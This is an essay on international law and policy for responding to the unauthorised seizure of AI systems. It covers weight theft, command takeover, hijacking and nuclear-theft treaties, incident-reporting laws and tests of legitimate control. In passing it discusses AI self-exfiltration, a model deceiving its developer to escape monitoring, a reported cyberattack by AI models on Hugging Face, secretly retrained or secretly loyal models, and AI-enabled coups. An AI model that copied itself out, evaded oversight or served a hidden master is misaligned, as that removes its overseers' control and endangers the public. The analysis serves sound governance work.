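# Defining triggers for an international response to the unauthorised seizure of AI systems

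## What a trigger does and what can be seized

A trigger is the part of an international agreement that says which event permits or obliges its members to act together. Collective-defence treaties contain one for armed attack. No treaty in force appears to contain one for the unauthorised seizure of an AI system. Such a seizure means stealing the data that make an advanced model work, or taking command of the model, without valid authority. Interest in the question has grown as the systems have become more valuable. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that advanced AI has gone from being commercial software to being something that states view as a strategic national asset.

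Suppose that a foreign intelligence service breaks into an American laboratory and copies the core of its most capable model. The laboratory notices some weeks later, but its customers see no change because the model still works. Existing law requires very little of other countries, such as Japan, Brazil or Germany, in response. They could protest, expel diplomats or, within the limits of their trade commitments, stop selling chips to the state responsible, since states may generally do such things anyway. But no rule specific to AI obliges them to do any of this, and nobody has the job of establishing whether the theft took place. An agreement with a trigger could oblige states to respond and give someone that job.

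### Copies, accounts and command

In this example, the service took the model's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

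In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained why thieves would want this file above all others. The weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that make training expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is the model's layout before training, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). But a thief who wants to run ten thousand copies at once still needs a data centre, and other states can look for data centres and refuse to supply them.

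Anyone who has a copy of a model can also use it without the developer's supervision. Some companies control every exchange with their models, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on these open-weight models "effectively meaningless". The holder of a stolen copy would be in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

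A customer with an account has less control over the model, because it stays on the developer's machines and the developer can watch the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. Account holders can still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training a second model on its answers. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed 151 million interactions with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and described them as a distillation effort. If the accusation is right, Alibaba gained some of Claude's abilities without obtaining its weights.

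Taking command of a running system does not require copying the model. Whoever has command can use the model, change its instructions or stop it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The Hindustan Times piece attributes the suspension of one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, to a private letter from the Trump administration, and criticises the lack of a statute, published standard or appeal process behind it. Whether the administration had valid authority is a separate question, but the episode shows that control can change hands, with effects in every country, while the weights stay where they are. A clause that covered only exfiltration, the copying of weights out of the environment where they are meant to stay, would not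 cover such a change of control.

The research know-how behind AI models can also be stolen, but it is hard to cover in a treaty. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can be very valuable. But know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and it leaks through conversation. A trigger that covered it would apply every time an engineer disclosed too much at a conference. Weights are easier to cover because they are a bounded object, and an inspector can at least ask how many copies exist and where.

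### How copying differs from taking an object

Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may learn of the theft only from network logs. The size of the files helps somewhat. RAND noted in 2024 that models running to terabytes are easier to guard and monitor than a small secret.

Recovering stolen plutonium ends the danger from that plutonium, but recovering a drive of stolen weights may not, because nobody can tell whether other copies exist and each copy is easy to duplicate. Publication makes the loss permanent. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control once weights are public, and governments can then act only at certain chokepoints. A collective response to stolen weights therefore has to focus on the period before the copy spreads, or on the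 computing power that copies run on, rather than chiefly on recovering the weights.

The seizure of a model also differs from ordinary theft in who is harmed. The law of theft developed around an owner who no longer has the thing taken, whereas the developer here keeps its model but loses exclusive control of it. The worse harm may come to people with no connection to the developer, if the new holder uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. This is the main reason other states might claim a say in the response.

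### The parts of a trigger

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO's members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, is probably the best-known trigger in international law. The table compares its parts with those an agreement on AI would need.

| Part | Article 5 | Agreement on AI seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Covered system | Members' territory in Europe and North America, with certain forces, ships and aircraft | AI systems above a stated level of capability |
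| Act | An attack | Copying the weights, or taking command of the system |
| Missing authority | Implied, since nobody authorises an attack on themselves | No valid permission from the legitimate controller, the person or body that the agreement recognises as entitled to direct the system |
| Threshold | The attack must be "armed" | A loss of control grave enough for collective action |
| Proof | The text sets no standard | Stated kinds of evidence, a standard and a time limit |
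| Declaring body | The article names none; in practice the allies decide together in the North Atlantic Council | A named person, council or group of states |
| Consequence | Each ally must assist, with "such action as it deems necessary" | A graded list, from consultation to coercion |

NATO has invoked Article 5 once. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, its Council announced that the article would apply if the attacks proved to have come from abroad. It confirmed that the article applied on 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence. The allies were therefore able to invoke the article within three weeks, even though it has no provision on proof and does not specify who declares that it applies.

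Article 5 worked because the whole world had seen the act, but hardly anyone will see model weights being copied. An engineer instructed to move weights to a new data centre takes the same technical steps as a thief, and the only difference is that the engineer has permission. An AI clause would depend most on the parts that Article 5 leaves blank or implicit, so its drafters would have to write them out. Article 5 is a better model for the consequences of a trigger. It obliges every ally to help but lets each choose how, which makes it easier for cautious governments to sign.

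### Who might seize a system

RAND's 2024 ranking remains the common reference for outside attackers and disloyal staff. It sorts operations into five classes by their resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who look for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services, which the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 should stop the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise.

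RAND's model system doubles its independent layers of security at each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

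The levels assume that the attacker is foreign, criminal or an insider. The host state, where the developer or its data centres are located, is a different kind of threat, because a president or general who already commands the guards does not need to break in. RAND did include armed break-in and military takeover among its 38 ways of reaching the weights, and it warned that companies in countries whose own intelligence services operate domestically would find protection much harder than its analysis implied. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to bring frontier AI under their control in any case, because the security risks are real. He fears "self-entrenching power concentration", with the systems in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

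An AI system might also seize itself. If it copied its own weights out without a human order, that would be self-exfiltration. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a cyberattack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face. This was an intrusion into somebody else's computers, not self-exfiltration, but it makes the possibility of self-exfiltration harder to dismiss.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

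Estimates made since 2024 put the leading laboratories around the middle of RAND's scale. In *Security*, an undated talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and getting to SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some SL4 measures. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or slightly below SL3, which would leave them able to withstand conventional attacks but exposed to espionage by technically advanced states.

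Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify that report, and two anonymous sources and one speaker's guess are weak evidence. Their accounts agree, however, and the companies' replies give little reason to think they overstate the vulnerability. OpenAI told reporters that it used multiple layers of protection. Anthropic accepted that countering advanced state-backed attackers required more investment. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew account of the same report, Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

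Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. According to ynet, the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND counted one certain and one arguable case in which a then-leading model permanently escaped its developer's control, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither case resembles a theft from a guarded system, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, Meta to researchers and Mistral to a customer.

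This clean record offers limited reassurance. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. A trigger that required public confirmation might therefore delay a response for a very long time.

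### Whether states need an international trigger

Many people would leave the seizure of AI systems to domestic law and counter-intelligence. Computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets are already crimes in the countries that build these models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Washington already has the legal powers it needs and should use them to sanction Chinese laboratories that commit industrial-scale fraud. That argument concerns covert extraction through accounts, but it also applies to the theft of weights. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls on Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Since no foreign government can bring a stolen copy back, work on security may well do more good than work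 on treaties. An international clause also has drawbacks. The victim might have to reveal how it detected the theft, a hostile member could use a false accusation as a pretext, and the most likely thief might refuse to sign, or sign and obstruct.

This view is largely right for criminals and insiders. American police can arrest an employee in San Francisco who tries to sell weights, and if they do so before he passes on the copy, other states do not need to respond. The view is much weaker for a foreign intelligence service, whose government will not hand over its officers and whose copy may run on servers in a third country. It fails altogether if the host state's leaders seize the system, because the police and prosecutors answer to them.

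Computing power gives states another reason to act jointly. Khawam's chokepoints work only if the states that control them act together, and chip makers, data centre owners and cloud providers are spread over several countries. A government acting alone can stop only its own suppliers from serving the thief. Joint action would be least effective against a large state with its own data centres, which could run a stolen model whatever other states decided.

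*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) observes that rivals sometimes cooperate when no single state can manage a risk. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides stood to gain if the other kept control of its arsenal, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The precedent supports the idea that a government can benefit when its rival keeps control of a dangerous system. It is weaker support for a duty to respond, because the United States shared only a simple safeguard and promised nothing about what it would do if a Soviet weapon went missing.

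## Stating which acts count as seizure

Copying a system's weights and taking command of it both have close counterparts in older treaties. Copying resembles the theft of nuclear material, which is dangerous and which thieves can carry across a border. Taking command resembles hijacking, in which people take control of a machine that someone else is entitled to direct. The treaties on both oblige states to help one another once the act has occurred, so a drafter can borrow wording for that duty as well as for the definition of the act.

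### Hijacking and nuclear theft

The Tokyo Convention of 1963 mostly covers crimes on board aircraft, but Article 11 defines a trigger for an international response. It applies when a person on board unlawfully interferes with, seizes or otherwise wrongfully controls an aircraft in flight "by force or threat thereof". All member states must then take appropriate measures to restore control to the "lawful commander", or to preserve his control if the act is about to happen. The country where the aircraft lands must let the passengers and crew travel on, and must return the aircraft and its cargo to whoever is lawfully entitled to them.

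The Tokyo Convention did not oblige states to punish hijackers. After a wave of hijackings in the late 1960s, states agreed the Hague Convention of 1970, under which a member that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The offence, defined in Article 1, covers anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully, by force, threats or any other form of intimidation, "seizes, or exercises control of, that aircraft", or who attempts to. Article 9 repeats the Tokyo duty to restore control. The convention therefore separates the offence, for which a court can punish a person, from the event that obliges states to act. A trigger for AI would serve the same purpose as Article 9, because states would need to respond within days and a conviction may take years or never come.

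Both treaties assumed that the hijacker was on the aircraft. The Beijing Protocol of 2010, which amends the Hague Convention, dropped that condition and added "any technological means" to the ways of seizing an aircraft. Someone who takes over the flight controls from a laptop on the ground now commits the same offence as an armed hijacker in the cabin. The Hague Convention covers aircraft in flight, from when the doors close after boarding until they open for disembarkation. The protocol extends this to aircraft "in service", from the start of pre-flight preparation until 24 hours after landing.

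For stolen weights, the closer model is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which was opened for signature in 1980 and amended in 2005. Its Article 5 applies to "theft, robbery or any other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, and to a credible threat of it. The state concerned must, as soon as possible, inform other states that appear to be affected. Members must help any state that asks, "to the maximum feasible extent" and in line with their national law, to recover and protect the material. They must also share information, coordinate their efforts and ensure the return of what was stolen. These duties apply once the material is taken, even if nobody has built a bomb or fallen ill.

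Under Article 7 of the same convention, possessing, using or transferring nuclear material without lawful authority is a crime only if it causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage. Theft and robbery of the material are crimes without that condition, presumably because the drafters thought that anyone who steals nuclear material is dangerous regardless of what they have done with it.

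### Wording the act

Lists of methods go out of date. The 1970 Hague Convention listed force, threats and intimidation, which was adequate at the time, but states took forty years to add technological means and another eight for the addition to take effect. A list of the ways to steal model weights would probably have gaps much sooner. A general formula such as "any unlawful taking" avoids this problem but gives a reluctant member room to argue that a particular event falls outside the definition.

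The nuclear convention combines the two methods by naming theft and robbery and then adding any other unlawful taking. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how companies can comply with EU rules on general-purpose AI, similarly states in its glossary that examples introduced by "including" are a minimum and not a complete list. An AI agreement could likewise combine a general description of seizure with a few examples that no member can dispute.

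The aircraft treaties required force or intimidation because a hijacker had to overcome a pilot. Someone who copies weights may never meet anyone. Hackers usually deceive somebody, for instance to obtain a password, but a disloyal engineer can copy the files with his own password and without lying, so a clause that required force or deception would not cover him. Neither the hacker nor the engineer has permission, and investigators can check that against the company's access records. Lack of authority is therefore the better test, although it requires deciding whose permission counts, which is hard when a government has taken over the laboratory.

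Whether the definition should require intent depends on its purpose. The Beijing Protocol and the criminal provisions of the nuclear convention require intent, as criminal law normally does, because they lead to the punishment of individuals. A trigger leads to an international response, not punishment. The members responding need to know that an unauthorised party has a copy, and waiting for proof of intent would delay them.

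A definition of seizure that leaves out intent need not turn every mistake into an international incident. For example, an employee might accidentally put weights on a server that outsiders can reach. If the company closes the server before anyone downloads the file, nobody has taken the weights. If a stranger downloads it first, they have obtained the weights without permission, and other states have much the same reason to worry as after a burglary.

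It is harder to decide whether attempts should count. All three aircraft instruments cover them in some form, and the nuclear convention extends its duty of cooperation to credible threats. Early warning matters even more for AI, because stolen copies are so hard to recover. But attempts on laboratories are probably routine, given the number of operations RAND thinks the top cyber powers can carry out, and a trigger that applied to every failed attempt would soon become meaningless. Attempts and credible threats could instead trigger only the lightest duties, such as warning other members and helping the laboratory defend itself, while measures against the culprit would require a completed act.

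### What AI incident laws count

A few jurisdictions have already defined incidents involving model weights, in laws that require companies to report them to a regulator. None of these laws obliges a government to act against a thief, but their wording shows which definitions legislators have been willing to accept.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The office's list of bills (Cal OES, 2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the law's date. New York's version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its amended text on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and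 it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against weights | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | The same | Access to or transfer of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or the model itself |
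| Harm that must follow | Death or bodily injury | The same | None in the Code's own wording, though the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm |
| Loss of control | An incident if it causes death or bodily injury | The same | A risk that companies must assess: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 5 days from awareness, for exfiltration |
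| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

The American laws have two further categories of incident. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from certain kinds of event. The other is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer in California must therefore report such deception even if nobody is hurt, but need not report that a foreign army has a copy of the model.

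The EU's position is less clear than the Code suggests. The binding rule is Article 55 of the AI Act. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, requires an incident or malfunction that leads to one of several harms:

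- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code adds the five-day deadline for exfiltration, but under its glossary the Act's definitions take precedence. A theft that has hurt nobody would therefore count only if losing exclusive control of the weights is itself serious harm to property, which is arguable either way.

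A second difficulty is that the wording of the Act and the Code suits a model that breaks out or attacks something, but is an odd fit for one that is stolen. Recital 115 of the Act, which explains the duty, applies where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code similarly sets its deadlines for cases in which the involvement of a company's model led to the breach. However, the Code expressly mentions exfiltration by unauthorised actors, which suggests that its drafters meant to include theft.

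Official guidance has not settled the point. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the separate duty for high-risk AI systems. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act*, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. A company that has signed the Code would be wise to report a theft within five days, but one that has not could argue that it owed no report, since the Code is voluntary.

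### When theft counts only after an injury

If a foreign intelligence service copies an American laboratory's best model, as in the earlier example, and nobody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 and the developer has nothing to report. If somebody uses the stolen copy a year later to write malicious software that disables a hospital, and a patient dies, the theft then qualifies. The developer has 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. But to discover it, the developer would have to connect the death to the theft of its weights, and the attackers have good reason to hide that connection.

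The 24-hour rule does not fill the gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death, but a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only after it has resulted in death or injury. If a laboratory knew that a terrorist group had its stolen weights and feared an attack within the week, the theft alone would not require it to report under either the 15-day or the 24-hour rule, though it might well call the FBI anyway.

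New York's original text was broader. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a safety incident was an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the compromise or release of model weights was one possible cause. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to the weights among its examples. The laboratory would probably have had to report the theft within 72 hours under that text, if the stolen model was dangerous enough. The amendment replaced the original text with California's wording, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as aligning the act with California law.

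There are reasonable arguments for requiring an injury in a state reporting law. Injuries are easier to verify than risks, and requiring one spares a small office from sorting through reports of every suspicious login. An emergency office in Sacramento could also do little about a foreign intelligence service.

None of this carries over well to an international trigger. The agreement's members could act against a theft, and could do most before the copy spread. A definition that required a death would start the collective response at about the time it stopped being useful. The nuclear convention's approach, in which the taking is enough, suits the purpose better. Some thefts of fairly harmless models would then count as seizures, so the agreement would need to filter them out through its list of covered systems and a separate threshold of gravity.

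### Distillation

The most common accusation against foreign AI companies in 2026 has been distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies warned in September that six China-based firms had used large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic had earlier written to a Senate committee accusing Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House had already described distillation as a national security concern in an April memorandum.

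The US government would therefore have a reason to want the definition to include distillation. The rival gains abilities that cost the developer a great deal to build and, if the accusations are right, does so by fraud and on an industrial scale. A model trained this way may also lack the original's safeguards.

Even so, including distillation would probably wreck the agreement. The method is ordinary and often lawful. Tom's Hardware, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), notes that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It also cites a South China Morning Post claim that the developer Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. Some developers buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations with a model. No one involved in such a sale need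 have broken into anything, and permitted and forbidden use may differ only in the terms of a service contract. If distillation counted, the September warning alone would amount to an allegation of six seizures, and governments would soon stop responding seriously to a trigger that common. China, which rejects the accusations and has promised countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain it, would have no reason to join.

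A narrower rule could exclude distillation, which leaves the weights where they are. The developer can still close the accounts used for it, and states can deal with it through sanctions and trade law. If someone managed to reconstruct the actual weights by querying a model, the definition should cover that, because it should apply to obtaining the weights by any method.

### Using somebody else's account

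Some account holders are not who they appear to be. The Atlantic Council analysis cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but current export law does not restrict the subsidiaries, so this route is legal. Tom's Hardware describes grey-market "transfer stations" that help customers get round geographical restrictions.

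Hijacking law suggests that seizure should mean taking control of the system. A passenger who buys a ticket under a false name has deceived the airline and may be dangerous, but he is not flying the aircraft. Similarly, a customer who uses a false name directs the model only in his own conversations. Someone who steals an administrator's password has taken control if he can rewrite the model's instructions for every user or lock the developer out.

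Excluding unauthorised use from the definition of seizure is hardest to defend for restricted models. Developers limit some systems to approved users because they could be used in cyberattacks, and the Atlantic Council piece names Anthropic's Fable and Mythos as models known for such abilities. If a contractor lends his login to a criminal group, the group can do real damage with an ordinary user's access. New York's original law treated any "unauthorized use" of a frontier model as a possible incident, which seems sensible for a reporting law but is probably too broad for a trigger. The developer can end the access as soon as it notices, without help from any other state, and the group keeps only the output it has already obtained.

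### Models that copy themselves

The aircraft treaties define their offences as the acts of a "person", and a court is unlikely to read that word to include software. The EU's Code avoids this problem because its definition covers exfiltration "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". It also classes self-exfiltration as an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

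*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act as a whole is poorly suited to AI agents. In the paper's account, the Act rests on the unstated assumptions that regulators can draw clear boundaries around a system at deployment and can divide responsibility among human actors. Both assumptions are harder to maintain for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A trigger modelled on hijacking law would have the same weakness unless its drafters specified that an AI system can itself commit a seizure.

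Naming the acts also means members need not argue about motive. If an outsider tricks a model into sending its weights to his server, investigators may never establish how responsible each was, but the weights have left without permission either way. A model has not seized anything if it backs itself up because an engineer with the right authority told it to. The harder cases will be agents that are given vague instructions, such as "keep this service running whatever happens", and copy themselves to a rented machine outside the company. A definition based on authority should treat unclear permission for such a step as no permission, or developers could excuse almost any escape after the fact.

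### Weights that the owner gives away

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Tom's Hardware notes, and downloading one is not seizure, because the owner has permitted it. It is also not seizure when an owner sells a copy to a foreign government. But an employee who posts the model file against the company's wishes acts without permission, and so does a researcher who receives a copy for study and passes it on, which is roughly how Meta lost control of its language model in 2023.

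A terrorist group with a powerful model is as dangerous when it downloaded the file legally as when it stole it. A rule about seizure therefore protects authority over a system, and protects safety only indirectly. States that want to stop owners from publishing dangerous weights need a different rule, on publication or export. They disagree sharply about what that rule should be, and are more likely to reach an agreement on theft if they do not have to settle that dispute first.

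### A draft definition

The following wording puts these choices together.

> "Unauthorised seizure" means any act by which a person, a state or an AI system, by any means and without valid authority from the legitimate controller, (a) obtains or passes on the weights of a covered system, or enough of them to reproduce its abilities, or (b) takes command of a covered system, including by altering its weights or instructions, or keeps the legitimate controller from changing or stopping it. Such an act is seizure whether or not any harm has followed. Examples include theft through a computer network, removal by an insider, the capture of a data centre and self-exfiltration. Further copies made from seized weights form part of the same seizure. Seizure does not include using a system with a customer's ordinary access, training another model on its outputs or obtaining weights that the legitimate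 controller has published. An attempt at seizure, or a credible threat of it, starts only the duties to warn and to assist.

The phrase *any act by which* limits the clause to things that somebody or something does. A fire that destroys a data centre is not seizure, because nobody gains control of the model.

The words *a person, a state or an AI system* cover a model that acts alone. *By any means* covers new methods of seizure, so the members would not have to wait for an amendment, as states waited forty years for the Beijing Protocol to update the Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking.

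The definition of seizure depends mainly on the phrase *without valid authority from the legitimate controller*. It covers people who never had permission and people who exceed the permission they had. It requires no force, deception or intent.

*Obtains or passes on* covers both ends of a transfer. A researcher who leaks a licensed copy already holds it lawfully, so his wrongful act is passing it on. A stranger who finds an unguarded file is covered because he obtains it, even if he passes it to no one.

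The phrase *enough of them to reproduce its abilities* covers thieves who take less than the whole file. Storing each weight less precisely can shrink the file by half or more, and the model usually still works. The compressed copy differs from the original in almost every number, so a clause that covered only exact copies would exclude it. Because a model may become dangerous before its training ends, the term *covered system* should also include versions saved during training. The aircraft treaties similarly extended their coverage from aircraft "in flight" to aircraft "in service", and the laws of California and New York already apply to developers that have only begun to train a frontier model.

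*Takes command* means gaining power over the whole system, so tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules in one conversation does not count. *Altering its weights or instructions* covers tampering, which both American laws also list. An intruder who secretly retrains a model to obey a hidden password has taken command of it, even though the developer still believes it controls the model.

The phrase *keeps the legitimate controller from changing or stopping it* covers a lockout, whether by a soldier at the data centre or by the model itself. It does not cover cutting off the electricity, because nobody is in command of a system that is not running. That is sabotage, which the nuclear convention covers in a separate paragraph added in 2005, and an AI agreement could also cover it separately.

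The phrase "whether or not any harm has followed" deliberately departs from California and New York law. The examples give members a set of cases they cannot dispute.

Because the definition includes *further copies*, members do not have to establish a new seizure each time a thief duplicates the file or gives it to an ally. They can extend the response to the next holder of the weights.

The exclusions protect ordinary customers, competitors and users of open models. *A customer's ordinary access* is worded narrowly so that it excludes access with a stolen administrator's password. If a rogue employee publishes the weights, the third exclusion does not apply, because the *legitimate controller* did not publish them. People who download the file in good faith would then technically take part in the seizure. The agreement should direct its measures only at those who run the model on a large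 scale.

The last sentence, on attempts and threats, follows the nuclear convention in treating a credible threat as a reason to cooperate, but the convention does not define "credible". An AI agreement should at least require something specific, such as a named target or evidence that the intruder is already inside the network, because laboratories receive vague threats all the time.

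## Deciding whose control is legitimate

The draft definition of seizure depends on "valid authority from the legitimate controller", which means nothing until the agreement names the controller. Suppose that soldiers enter an American data centre and order the engineers to hand over the administrator passwords. Most people would call this a requisition if the soldiers act under a statute that Congress passed and a court has upheld, but a seizure if they act for a president who dissolved Congress that morning.

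Older treaties seldom had to deal with this problem. The Tokyo Convention restores control of an aircraft to its "lawful commander" without defining the term. A definition is rarely needed because the airline appoints the captain before take-off. The amended nuclear convention excludes most official activities of a state's own armed forces, provided that other rules of international law govern them. An AI agreement that copied this exclusion would not cover the soldiers in the data centre, regardless of who sent them.

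### Four tests of authority

An agreement could identify the legitimate controller by company law, by the host state's law, by the host state's law subject to constitutional limits, or by an international register.

Under an ownership test, the legitimate controller is whoever company law entitles to direct the developer, usually its board. This protects the company and its shareholders, and it clearly excludes a foreign spy or a disloyal engineer who copies the weights. It is much less useful against the company's own leaders. A founder who holds most of the votes can usually replace the board, so he would remain the legitimate controller even while using the model to undermine a government. The test also counts too much as seizure, because if only the owner can give authority, a safety regulator who takes over a dangerous model against the board's wishes has seized it.

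A host-law test accepts any act that the law of the host state permits. It protects the host government, and governments would find it the easiest test to agree to because it leaves their powers unchanged. However, it misses a seizure by anyone who can rewrite the law or ignore the courts. The president who dissolved Congress could authorise the soldiers by decree, and other states would have to accept the seizure.

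Under a constitutional test, foreign governments accept the host state's law only while the people applying it hold office and use their powers in line with the constitution. This protects the host's citizens, legislature and courts, and it covers the president who has dissolved Congress. It does not cover a leader who first changes the constitution by formally correct steps. It also requires foreign governments to interpret another state's constitution, often within days, and it adds little where the constitution puts few limits on rulers.

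With a register, the host state would tell an international body in advance who may direct each covered system and how that may change. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which every aircraft on international routes has the nationality of the state that registered it. A register protects the other members because they can compare what happened with what the host state declared. It would not reveal systems that a state keeps secret, or a registered controller who starts using the system for a new purpose.

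The table applies the tests to four events.

| Event | Ownership | Host law | Constitutional limits | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service copies the weights | Seizure | Seizure | Seizure | Seizure |
| A regulator takes over a dangerous model under a valid statute, against the board's wishes | Seizure | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if the entry provides for it |
| A president who has dissolved the legislature sends troops to take command | Seizure | Lawful if his decrees count as law | Seizure | Seizure, unless the entry already gives him command |
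| A founder with most of the votes secretly makes the model loyal to himself | Lawful | Lawful unless a statute forbids it | Lawful unless a statute forbids it | Seizure if the entry requires anyone else's consent |

All four tests give the right answer for the foreign spy. They differ on people who already have some authority, and the register handles these cases best because its drafters can decide in advance what an entry must contain.

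### When the host state's leaders take control

The fullest account of how leaders might misuse such authority is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They start from the fact that even dictators need other people. A coup needs soldiers who will obey, and a government needs officials who will carry out its orders. AI that could replace both would remove that check. The paper identifies three dangers:

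- **Singular loyalty**, where AI systems openly obey one leader above the law.
- **Secret loyalty**, where someone builds systems that pretend to serve everyone but obey a hidden master, and that pass the loyalty on to the systems they help design.
- **Exclusive access**, where a few officials or executives keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

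"AI-Enabled Coups", a paper Forethought published in April 2025, expects the threat to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Its scenarios are speculative, and it says that all three dangers it describes require AI far more capable than the systems of the time. But coups have been common. The paper counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

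The scenarios matter for a trigger because most of their steps look lawful. A president might begin by requiring early access to new models on security grounds. Congress might then put all frontier development into one government project, which might restrict its best system to a few cleared officials. The president might next insist that military AI obey him as commander-in-chief, without settling what it should do if his orders break the law. He would use the systems to disband the legislature only after these steps.

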